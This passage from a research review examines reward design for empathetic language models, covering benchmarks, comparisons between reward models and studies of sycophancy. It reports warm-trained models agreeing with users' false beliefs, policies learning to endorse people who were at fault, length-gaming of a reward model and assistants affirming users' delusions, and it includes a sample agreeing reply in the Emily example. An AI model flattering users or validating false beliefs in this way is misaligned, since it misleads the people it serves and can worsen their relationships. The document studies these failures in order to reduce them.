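*HEART* (2026) tests replies that come partway through a conversation. It uses 300 conversation histories from ESConv, 20 of them rewritten to make the seeker hostile. Sixteen models and twelve people, some of them clinicians, wrote the supporter's next message, with three human replies to each history. Every reply had to be one to three sentences long, so length can't explain much of the result. Raters who didn't know the source chose the model's reply in 46.8 percent of comparisons and the human's in 35.8 percent, and the rest were ties. These figures include weak models, so they probably understate how well the best models did.

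The table shows some of the ratings, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. The human entry uses the best of the three human replies to each history. The last column is an index of general ability in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Writer | HEART rating | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1612 | 66 |
| Polaris 4.0 | 1604 | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1562 | 55 |
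| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1541 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1539 | 42 |
| Best human reply | 1510 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1478 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1471 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1415 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1385 | 23 |
| Original ESConv reply | 1343 | |

Eight of the sixteen models rank above the best human replies. The original ESConv replies come last, below every model, which is awkward for methods such as DecoupledESC that treat those replies as the standard to aim for. A developer who trained a strong general model to imitate them might well make it worse. (The ESConv supporters were chatting live, though, and didn't write each message to win a comparison.)

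The comparison slightly favored the models because their prompt told them to acknowledge feelings, while the instructions for people emphasized a natural tone and respect for boundaries. The paper is also unclear about whether the ratings come from people or LLM judges. Polaris, which ranked second, belongs to Hippocratic AI, the company behind the benchmark. If that rank is accurate, it counts against the skeptic, because the company credits Polaris's performance to domain-specific training.

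With hostile seekers, the leading models only matched human supporters. The models tended to repeat reassurance and suggestions, while the humans more often named the tension or set a boundary. Twenty conversations are too few for a firm conclusion, but general training may be weakest when a seeker rejects comfort.

HEART also provides evidence on whether a general model could supply the reward. LLM judges agreed with human raters 78.7 percent of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another (79.5 percent). However, the LLM judges had a rubric based on communication research, and the human raters did not. Agreement fell to 61.3 percent when the raters were divided, and when the judges disagreed with the raters, they tended to favor warm replies that ignored the details of the conversation. A policy trained on those judgments could learn to give the same generic comfort that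 critics attribute to ordinary preference labels.

### Whether larger models make special training unnecessary

If ordinary training eventually teaches a model everything that a psychology-grounded reward would, larger models should benefit less from that reward. Huang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with CARE and tested them on EQ-Bench3, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Under the same judge and without CARE, GPT-5.5 scored 83.35, Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.65 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 79.30.

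| Qwen3 size | Before CARE | After CARE | Gain | Share of the gap to GPT-5.5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 61.60 | 68.22 | 6.62 | 30% |
| 14B | 68.88 | 73.98 | 5.10 | 35% |
| 32B | 73.50 | 76.35 | 2.85 | 29% |

The gain from CARE shrinks by more than half from the smallest model to the largest. At 32B it is only a little larger than the trained model's standard deviation of 2.50, so it could be partly chance. The untrained 14B model scored about as well as the trained 8B model, and the untrained 32B model about as well as the trained 14B model. A developer could therefore get a similar score without CARE by using a model about twice as large.

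The last column supports a different reading, since CARE closed roughly the same share of the gap to GPT-5.5 at every size. Scores have less room to rise as they approach the top, so a psychology-grounded reward might keep helping larger models, though by fewer points. Results from three sizes of one model, all well below the frontier, aren't enough to tell which reading is right. The test also covers only EQ-Bench3, whereas CARE's largest gains at 7B came in conversations with simulated seekers.

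(EQ-Bench3 scores from different papers aren't comparable. In PERM's tests, Qwen3-4B scored 83.1 before any training, almost the same as GPT-5.5 here.)

HEART partly supports the scale argument. Its ratings correlate at 0.70 with general ability, which accounts for about half of the variation between models. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview has almost the same general ability as GPT-5 and is rated 141 points lower, while GPT-4.1 mini beats both Gemini models despite a much lower ability score. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly six times as many parameters as the 70B version but leads it by only 30 points, which means it wins about 54 percent of comparisons. Post-training evidently matters a great deal, which weakens the claim that size alone will be enough, but that training could still have used ordinary preference data.

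*TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scored models on ESConv for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.95, DeepSeek-V3.2 4.63 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 4.59, while three specialized counselling models scored between 3.14 and 3.39. These scores are a good reason for a user to choose the general models, but they are weak evidence about training data because the specialized models are also much smaller.

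*MindEval* (2025), which tests mental health support over many turns, found much more room for improvement. Average scores ranged from 2.16 for a small Qwen model to 3.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it concludes that even frontier models are probably unsuitable for mental health applications. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 outranked the 27-billion-parameter version. *MindEval* attributes some of the weaknesses to training that favors long answers, frequent reassurance and agreeing with the user. If so, more of the same training could strengthen these habits.

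### What the frontier models learned from

The skeptic's best examples may be models trained on more than general preference data. Developers of frontier models don't publish their preference data, which may include labels from clinicians or rubrics based on psychology. Clinicians helped OpenAI with an update to GPT-5, so GPT-5.5's lead on EQ-Bench3 can't be attributed to general preference data alone. The studies with GPT-4 are somewhat better evidence, because the version that outscored the crisis-line volunteers dates from January 2024, well before that update, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what its labelers were told about empathy.

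### Preference data from the right domain

Preference labels may work without a psychological theory as long as they come from emotional conversations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have tested this in *Echo-N1*. They trained reward models for an AI companion on dialogues from human annotators, who also checked the preference labels.

However, the preference pairs came from replies a language model wrote and graded, not simply from annotators picking the reply they liked. The model first read each conversation, inferred what the user was like and wrote guidelines for a good reply, based on a set of "core empathetic principles". It then wrote five replies and graded them from 1 to 5, and the annotator who had originally labeled the conversation checked the results. The model rewrote weaker replies until it had an ideal version. Each pair used this version as the chosen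 reply and a low-graded one as the rejected reply.

Zhang and colleagues designed the process this way because they expected annotators working alone to favor replies they would like themselves, whatever the user wanted. The labels therefore combine written principles, a language model's judgment and a human check. The principles are broad advice on understanding and adapting to a user, much looser than Barrett-Lennard's cycle. *Echo-N1* suggests that a detailed theory may be unnecessary, but it doesn't test preferences without any theory.

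The reward models then had to identify the better reply in new pairs. Some pairs came from the same annotators as the training data, and others contained replies from Kimi K2, another language model.

| Judge | Same annotators | Replies from Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 77.65% | 56.57% |
| Echo-N1's 32B judge | 93.30% | 69.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a long prompt | 88.83% | 91.97% |
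| WorldPM, trained on the same pairs | 98.00% | 78.29% |

The first three judges had to choose the correct reply in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. WorldPM gives each reply a number, so guessing would score 50 percent, which makes its results look better than they should next to the others.

Training on these pairs improved the 32B judge on both tests, but its accuracy still fell by 24 points on replies from Kimi K2. Gemini judged those replies far better without training on the pairs, using a prompt of thousands of tokens that expert psychologists had helped write. The best judge of unfamiliar replies was therefore a general model with psychology in its instructions, which suggests that the two approaches work well together.

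WorldPM judged familiar pairs most accurately but worked worst as a reward. The chosen replies were usually longer than the rejected ones, so WorldPM learned to favor length, and during reinforcement learning the policy's replies quickly grew to the maximum length allowed. Echo-N1's own judge avoided this. It writes out its reasoning before comparing the policy's reply with a reference reply, and the policy earns a point only if its reply wins. How a reward model uses preference data can therefore matter as much as where the data came from.

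On an early version of the EMPA test, a 32B model went from 0 successes in 30 scenarios to 14 after training with this judge and a second reward for sounding human. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B still succeeded much more often. That fits the skeptic's prediction that large general models will outperform small specialized ones, though Gemini was also the judge.

### Rated highly but chosen less often

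A general model could win every comparison of replies and still not be what people want. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a person or ChatGPT-4o would respond to them. They always knew the source, and rated each response after reading it. The last column shows how much higher they rated ChatGPT's empathy on a seven-point scale. The first study used a combined score for empathy and feeling comforted.

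| Study | Participants | Situations | Chose a human | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Imagined suffering | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Imagined suffering | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Imagined good and bad events | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Events in their own lives | 58.4% | 0.26 |

In the third study, ChatGPT's lead was small because the human responses came from crisis responders and other people selected for their empathy. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and picked a source for each. They later received responses written for up to two of these situations. This was the most realistic of the four studies, and participants again preferred people as the source but rated ChatGPT's responses higher.

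The ratings may be biased in ChatGPT's favor, because participants rated only the responses they had chosen to receive. In the fourth study, anyone who picked a human all six times never rated ChatGPT, so the comparison left out the people most opposed to it. The preference for humans was modest, and about a quarter of participants in that study chose ChatGPT most of the time.

These results weaken the claim that high ratings are enough, but they aren't evidence for psychology-grounded training. Someone who wants to hear from a person will probably avoid a chatbot whether it learned from general preferences or a theory of empathy. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) about the research, Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available. All four studies offered a person as the alternative, so they can't show how people would choose between a chatbot and no response.

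## The case that rewarding empathy has costs of its own

Some researchers question the goal of making a model as empathetic as possible. They argue that a model trained to be warm may tell people what they want to hear, even when it is untrue or against their longer-term interests, and that this could happen whether the reward comes from counsellors, a theory or ordinary preference labels.

### Training models to sound warm

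The best-known evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer. Its instructions, given in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use caring language, reassure users, validate their feelings and leave every fact unchanged. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

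The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested versions of the questions with added sentences that expressed an emotion, an attitude toward the model or a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

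| Question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.4 |
| With any emotion | 8.9 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but on unaltered questions the average for each test was between 4.9 and 8.6.)

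False beliefs account for only about 4 points of the 11-point increase in errors, because in the same analysis the warm models made 6.8 points more errors even on questions with no belief or emotion added. Warm training made the models more sycophantic, but most of the increase came from a general loss of accuracy.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations didn't necessarily increase errors. Reply length explained little of the effect. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have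 missed the problem.

The study trained models to copy warm replies, without a reward model. The replies answered every kind of question, including technical ones, and nothing in training penalized a wrong answer. A reward could include such a penalty, and most empathy rewards apply only to emotional conversations. The result is still relevant to reward design because the rewriting was supposed to change only the style. If learning a style can make a model less accurate, a reward for tone might too.

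### Whether warmth was to blame

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) attribute these declines to the fine-tuning data. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three 8-billion-parameter models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used (general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine).

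| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. This result and the cold control could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues ran that control only on their larger models, and small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning. The original replies also came from older versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model may have improved the replies it rewrote.

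A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the case against warmth more than their title suggests. They trained models on 4,803 examples closer to the test questions, with replies that were either warm throughout or adapted to the task, such as direct for mathematics and firm about users' mistakes. Knowledge and medical scores barely changed in most cases. But on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell in all three warm models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The models with adapted tone were always more honest than the warm ones, by 7 to 29 points. Some of that difference may come from the examples of firm correction, but uniform warmth evidently reduces honesty, and a more selective tone can limit the loss.

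### How agreement affects people

Someone who asks a model whether they treated a friend badly can't look up the answer, as they could for the shape of the Earth, and the model's agreement may change what they do next. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. Participants got replies that either approved or disapproved of their behavior in a conflict, then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

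| Participants | Situation | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined conflict; warm or neutral wording | +62% | −28% |
| 801 | Imagined conflict; reply described as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| 800 | Real past conflict, discussed in a live chat | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest with real conflicts, where willingness to repair was about half a point lower on a 7-point scale, still a noticeable change after a chat of only eight turns. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of participants who had received agreeing replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

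These figures compare agreement with disapproval, so they don't measure how far agreement moved people from where they started. Some of the difference may exist because criticism made people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues found it hard to include a neutral reply because people often read neutrality as approval.

The first experiment also varied warmth separately from agreement. Whether replies were friendly and informal or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. So in this setting the harm came from endorsing what people had done, regardless of tone. This is encouraging for empathy rewards, provided they can reward warmth without also rewarding agreement.

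Ratings from users would probably reward both. Participants rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted the model more, which is consistent with OpenAI's experience when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for GPT-4o. Asking raters about empathy instead may not solve this, because *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people tended to find replies more empathetic when they perceived them as more sycophantic.

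### Reliance on the model

People who got agreeing replies were also about 13 percent more willing to return to the model with similar questions. An intention to return, measured after one session, is far from dependence. Evidence about longer use is mostly observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots over time and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less in-person time with other people. Initial intensity of use did not by itself predict later well-being. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people who were already withdrawing from friends may have turned to a chatbot as a result.

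In the chat histories examined in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants tended to express dependency after they had disclosed a problem and received comfort, which suggests how support could encourage reliance. One participant was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". A policy trained to comfort seekers and keep them talking, as PERM's reception grade encourages, would be good at providing that comfort. But the study had no comparison group, and comfort may have been what that participant needed.

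None of the rewards described so far measures whether a seeker comes to rely on the model too much. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, warning that their adaptive reward could make a policy more persuasive as well as more supportive. Simulation might eventually provide a measure. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is simulating repeated conversations to learn how harmless encouragement can become an unhealthy attachment. The team is also studying court documents from cases of alleged harm.

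### Validating a feeling without endorsing a belief

Counselling theory offers a way to separate warmth from agreement. Carl Rogers described empathy as sensing a client's feelings as if they were your own, without losing the "as if". A therapist who does this can understand why a client feels betrayed without concluding that anyone betrayed him. A reward based on that distinction could, in principle, penalize flattery. But the same sentence can be supportive in one conversation and harmful in another, as *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out, so a judge can't rely on the wording alone.

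Supporting users without affirming false beliefs is harder in long conversations. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimizing models for users' well-being, describes reports of delusional spirals in which users said they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing. The assistant kept affirming their interpretation when it could have offered a mundane explanation. Relatives who read the exchanges found that the users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for their delusions.

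Suppose Emily is looking forward to lunch with a friend, who texts, "Can't do Saturday after all. Enjoy the quiet!" Emily decides that the friend is mocking her for staying at home with a baby, and wants to block her. In fact the friend has to work and meant the message kindly, but neither Emily nor the model knows that.

An agreeing reply might read, "What a cruel thing to send an exhausted mother. You deserve so much better, and I'd block her too. I'm always here for you."

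A questioning reply might be: "It hurts to lose a lunch you were counting on, and I can see why that last line stung. I can't tell what she meant by it. Has she been short with you before? You could ask her before you decide whether to block her."

These are plausible grades out of 5, using a criterion for warmth and two of PsyCoPref's therapeutic principles:

| Criterion | Agreeing reply | Questioning reply |
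|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 5 | 4 |
| Self-exploration | 1 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 2.7 | 4.3 |

A reward for warmth alone would teach the policy to agree with Emily. Adding the other two criteria ranks the questioning reply higher, but the result depends on how the judge interprets autonomy. A judge could decide that the agreeing reply respects Emily's choice to block her friend and the questioning reply second-guesses it. If their autonomy grades were 5 and 3, their averages would be 3.7 and 4.0. PsyCoPref's one-point rule would discard this pair, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

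A policy could also score well on all three criteria while endorsing the false belief. The reply "That was cruel of her. How long has she been treating you like this, and what do you want to do about it?" could get 5 for warmth, 4 for self-exploration and 5 for autonomy. Its average of 4.7 is higher than the questioning reply's, but it might do the most harm of the three replies because it prompts Emily to look for more evidence against her friend.

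The missing criterion is whether the reply treats Emily's guess about her friend's motives as fact. Some existing rewards come close. CARE's cognitive dimension rewards helping the seeker reframe a situation, and PERM's bystander grade penalizes unsupported assumptions about intent. A penalty for flattery wouldn't be enough, because the reply that asks how long this has been going on doesn't praise Emily. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviors for a similar reason.

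Questioning the user's account also carries a risk. If the friend really had been mocking Emily for months, the questioning reply could make her feel that one more person doubts her. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of 500 scenarios, therefore scores sycophancy and validation separately. Seven of its ten rules concern whether the model abandons a position it should keep, and the other three concern whether it acknowledges what the user has shared without inventing worries or overriding the user's decisions. A reward with the same two scores would at least stop a policy from making up for false agreement with extra kindness.

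### Sycophancy and accuracy after empathy training

Few studies have directly measured the costs of rewarding empathy. Developers of empathy rewards have usually checked for side effects with tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following, as Wang and colleagues did for RLVER and Huang and colleagues did for CARE. Those tests are useful but can miss side effects, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on standard tests while making more factual errors. *Can You Break RLVER?* (Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RLVER's empathy tests assume cooperative, honest users, whereas real people may press a model for unconditional validation.

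The most direct test of a theory-based reward is a small experiment by Shi and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PERM's code and data but used a different judge, GLM-4-9B.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 35% | 29% |
| Resisting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 77% | 77% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 61% | 63% |
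| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 26% | 20% |
| Non-sycophantic answers | 3.6% | 3.1% |

The drop in the knowledge score is the most worrying, at about 30 more wrong answers out of 500. Some of these could be correct answers marked wrong for their wording, because the test requires the answer to match a reference. The drop in honesty is only seven or eight answers out of 125 and could be chance. The sycophancy test is almost uninformative because the model already gave the sycophantic answer 96 percent of the time before training. The experiment was a single run, with no comparison model trained on a reward unrelated to empathy, so it can't show that PERM's criteria caused the losses.

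The stronger evidence concerns RLVER. In its training scenarios, 24.6 percent of the simulated seekers secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, varied this share from 0 to 50 percent and kept the rest of the training the same. They then gave the trained policies 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half by people other users had judged at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

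The untrained model endorsed 34 percent of the at-fault posters. After training without validation-seekers, it endorsed 34 to 36 percent. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of simulated people who were validation-seekers raised the figure by 3 or 4 points, depending on the judge. So the mix of simulated people made the policy more sycophantic, not empathy training by itself.

The policy did not single out the seekers who want agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that it became readier to endorse everyone, and they used two quantities from signal-detection theory to separate this from a loss of judgment:

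discrimination = z(share of not-at-fault posters endorsed) − z(share of at-fault posters endorsed)

threshold = −½ × (z(share of not-at-fault posters endorsed) + z(share of at-fault posters endorsed))

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The untrained model endorsed 61 percent of not-at-fault posters and 34 percent of at-fault posters, which gives a discrimination of 0.69 and a threshold of 0.07. A model that endorsed 75 and 49 percent would have almost the same discrimination, 0.70, but a threshold of −0.32. The real policies changed in much the same way, in that they could tell the two groups apart as well as before but endorsed more people in both.

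Asking for honesty hardly reduced the effect of training with validation-seekers, which raised endorsement by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong and by 13 points for those who made no request. The policy did learn to flatter selectively when Zhang and colleagues revealed each seeker's goal during training. It then endorsed at least 96 percent of the people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault. Ordinary seekers rarely state such a goal, and their opening messages gave the policy little indication of it.

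Standard tests didn't detect the change. EQ-Bench 3 scores showed no pattern as the share of validation-seekers rose, and scores on an established sycophancy test stayed within about 4 points of the untrained model's. ELEPHANT's measure of emotional validation didn't rise either, because it also counts warm replies that tell the poster they were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models released by other teams on posters who were at fault and asked for honesty. Endorsement rose from 30 percent in Kardia-R1's base model to 64 percent in Kardia-R1, but only by about 3 points in one version of RLVER. It didn't clearly rise in MINT-4B, which Zhan and colleagues trained with an empathy reward. The increase therefore isn't inevitable, though these models differ from their base models in too many ways to identify the cause. The controlled experiments used mainly one small model and one kind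 of simulated seeker, and covered single replies to English posts.

Neither study compares a psychology-grounded reward with a general one on sycophancy, so it is still unknown whether grounding helps or hurts. RLVER's reward draws on little psychological theory, and the one test of PERM has no control.

It is also unclear how to prevent this. When Zhang and colleagues added penalties for endorsement, the results differed between training runs, and in some cases endorsement rose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a change to preference training that prevents agreement from increasing and otherwise alters the resulting policy as little as possible, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that exact method. Leaving validation-seekers out of the simulation kept endorsement from rising, but the policy then wouldn't be trained on conversations with people who want to hear that they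 did nothing wrong, including those who are right about that.

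## Does psychological grounding beat generic rewards in direct comparisons?

Few experiments have directly compared a psychology-grounded reward with a general one. The table lists the published results. The EQ-Bench3 rows are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 60.1 before training. The general reward in those rows comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model that gives each reply a single score.

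| Grounded reward and test | General | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| PARTNER, on EQ-Bench3 (0 to 100) | 62.3 | 59.7 |
| RLVER, on EQ-Bench3 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| PERM, on EQ-Bench3 | 62.3 | 66.6 |
| PERM, people's choice for empathy, everyday messages | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| PERM, people's choice for empathy, EQ-Bench3 scenarios | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kardia-R1 with Qwen2.5-7B, rated empathy (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 3.79 |
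| Kardia-R1 with Gemma-2B, rated empathy | 3.66 | 3.68 |
| PsyCoPref reward model, on PsyCoPref's test pairs | 87.3% at best | 98.1% |

In Wang and colleagues' EQ-Bench3 comparison, PERM's reward, based on the empathy cycle, beat the general reward model. PARTNER's reward, based on EPITOME, did worse than the general model and left the policy slightly below its starting score. So basing a reward on a theory of empathy is not enough to make it good. RLVER, whose reward is the simulated seeker's mood and draws on little theory, finished about level with the general model.

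### How solid PERM's lead is

Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, but the noise can be roughly estimated from one of their baselines. They ran the untrained model eight times and recorded its highest score, 61.6. The best of eight random draws is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so if 60.1 is a typical score, one standard deviation is about 1 point. That fits the 0.6 to 2.6 points that Huang and colleagues found when they tested PERM with several random seeds. PERM's 4.3-point lead over the general reward model is therefore probably real. The general model's 2.6-point lead over PARTNER is less certain, and its 0.5-point lead over RLVER is too small to distinguish from noise.

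The PERM paper claims in its abstract to improve on the best earlier methods by over 10 percent, but the 10.8 percent in its results table is the improvement over the untrained model. PERM's improvement over the general reward model is 6.9 percent.

EQ-Bench3 also gives seven separate scores, each out of 20, and PERM led the general reward model on all of them, by 0.5 points for social dexterity and by 0.9 to 1.2 for the rest. If grading the policy's analysis had mainly taught it to understand people, PERM's lead should have been largest for depth of insight and emotional reasoning, but it was 1.1 points on each, the same as for warmth. Such an even pattern could come from something that raises every score at once, and length is an obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues applied PERM's length penalty in all their reinforcement learning runs, but a comforting reply can get much longer before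 the penalty starts. PERM's reply to Emily is more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues report that PERM improved all six measures, including fluency and colloquial style, on 415 synthetic everyday conversations from a company the paper doesn't name. A theory of empathy gives no reason to expect more fluent sentences, so PERM may simply have improved the policy's writing in general, which is useful but isn't what the theory was meant to do.

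The comparison with the general reward model also uses only one policy model. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B with PERM as well. In their appendix, they say they compare PERM with the general reward model on both, but the table includes only the untrained models and PERM.

### What 68 people preferred

Wang and colleagues then asked 68 people from an online panel to choose between pairs of replies, without knowing which model wrote each one. For each comparison, a participant saw five cases and judged which reply better grasped the user's emotions and tried to take care of them. Participants also judged which reply would better solve the situation, by making the user feel better or resolving a conflict. The table shows how often people preferred PERM to the general reward model, with the paper's 95 percent margins.

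| Question | Everyday messages | EQ-Bench3 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 50.0% ± 10.3 | 66.7% ± 9.7 |
| Solving the situation | 61.1% ± 10.7 | 72.2% ± 9.3 |

The abstract reports a 70 percent preference for PERM. Against the general reward model, the four figures average 62.5 percent, and only the one for solving the situation reaches 70. The tie on empathy counts most against PERM. People found the general reward model's policy just as empathetic in its replies to everyday messages like Emily's, even though those messages come from EmpatheticDialogues, the dataset that supplied PERM's training messages.

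Even these margins may be too narrow. Each percentage probably counts people, sorted by which model they chose more often over their five cases, but most of the printed margins are what 90 independent choices would give. All four percentages match whole numbers of people out of 18 (9, 11, 12 and 13). The shares preferring PERM to the untrained model for empathy, 62.5 and 68.8 percent, match 10 and 11 out of 16, and two groups of 18 plus two groups of 16 make 68. If so, the margin around 66.7 percent would be about 22 points, and chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 5 about one time in ten. The study would then be too small to separate PERM from the general reward model on either question.

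### When the same model labels the training and the test

The most impressive results in favor of grounding come from Zhang, Eack and Chen, who tested reward models on 2,324 held-out pairs from PsyCoPref. HelpSteer2, in the table, is a general preference dataset.

| Judge | Correct on PsyCoPref's test pairs |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 57.9% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron reward model, 70B | 87.3% |
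| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted to rank the replies | 88.2% |
| Llama 8B trained on HelpSteer2 | 81.7% |
| Llama 8B trained on HelpSteer2 and PsyCoPref | 97.5% |
| Llama 8B trained on PsyCoPref | 97.8% |

The scores of the three general reward models at the top span 29 points, so the grounded model's lead depends heavily on which one it is compared with. The lead is 40 points over the smallest and about 10 over Nemotron.

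GPT-4o labeled both the training pairs and the test pairs, using the same seven principles. If GPT-4o, for example, rates replies that end with a question higher than therapists would, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to do the same. On the test pairs affected by this bias, that model will score higher than one that judges replies as a therapist would.

The grounded 8B model's 10-point lead over Nemotron on this test doesn't settle which of the two a therapist would agree with more often. The two therapists who checked a sample of PsyCoPref agreed with GPT-4o's labels 88.5 percent of the time on average. As a rough estimate, if that rate held for the test pairs, a model that always made the same choice as a therapist would score 88.5 percent, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B. Out of 1,000 pairs, the therapist would disagree with GPT-4o on 115. The grounded model differs from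 GPT-4o on only 22, so it must differ from the therapist on at least 93. Overall, it would match the therapist on 86 to 91 percent of pairs. Nemotron differs from GPT-4o on 127 pairs, so it could match the therapist on anywhere from 76 to 99 percent, depending on which pairs those are.

The calculation is slightly unfair to PsyCoPref. Each test pair contains the best- and worst-scoring replies to a message, so therapists would probably agree with those labels more often than with those in the sample they checked.

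The replies in the two sets are also alike, because the same pool of twenty models wrote both. Some models won far more often than others, so a reward model could score well partly by recognizing a winner's style. Such familiarity can matter a lot. WorldPM, the general reward model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned for *Echo-N1*, lost about 20 points when another model wrote the replies.

RewardBench, a general test for reward models, avoids the problem because its labels aren't based on PsyCoPref's principles. Adding PsyCoPref to HelpSteer2 raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.6 to 86.1 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 86.6 to 87.2 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. These gains are small and may come partly from having more pairs of any kind, but they suggest that training on counselling pairs doesn't make a reward model less accurate in general. RewardBench doesn't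 test counselling, however, and nobody has published the accuracy of a PsyCoPref model on counselling pairs that someone else labeled.

### What changed besides the theory

A developer who replaces a general reward with a grounded one usually changes several other things too. The four rewards on EQ-Bench3 differ in nearly every respect.

| Reward | Scorer | What it produces | Training messages |
|---|---|---|---|
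| General | Skywork-Reward-V2 | One number | 3,000 from EmpatheticDialogues |
| PARTNER | Classifiers built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 | Classifier scores | The same 3,000 |
| RLVER | A simulated seeker | The seeker's final mood | Its own scenarios |
| PERM | GPT-4o-mini | Four grades, each by a written rubric | The same 3,000 |

The last column contains PERM's best control, a policy trained with a general reward model. That policy and PERM's learned from the same messages, so the choice of messages can't explain the difference between them. The choice of messages could explain RLVER's score, because Wang and colleagues tested the released RLVER model without retraining it.

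The difference in scorers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Zhou and colleagues tested both GPT-4o-mini, PERM's scorer, and Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same counselling pairs. GPT-4o-mini picked the counsellor's reply 83.7 percent of the time, while five versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 ranged from 73.1 percent, for one built on Llama 3.1 8B, to 83.7 percent, for one built on Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues don't name the version they used. If it was the Llama one, PERM's scorer was already about ten points better at judging counselling without PERM's rubrics. PARTNER's classifiers, by contrast, were at a disadvantage because they were trained on short posts from peer-support sites, where most replies scored low for empathy. They probably score a modern model's replies near the top every time, which leaves little difference between scores for reinforcement learning to use.

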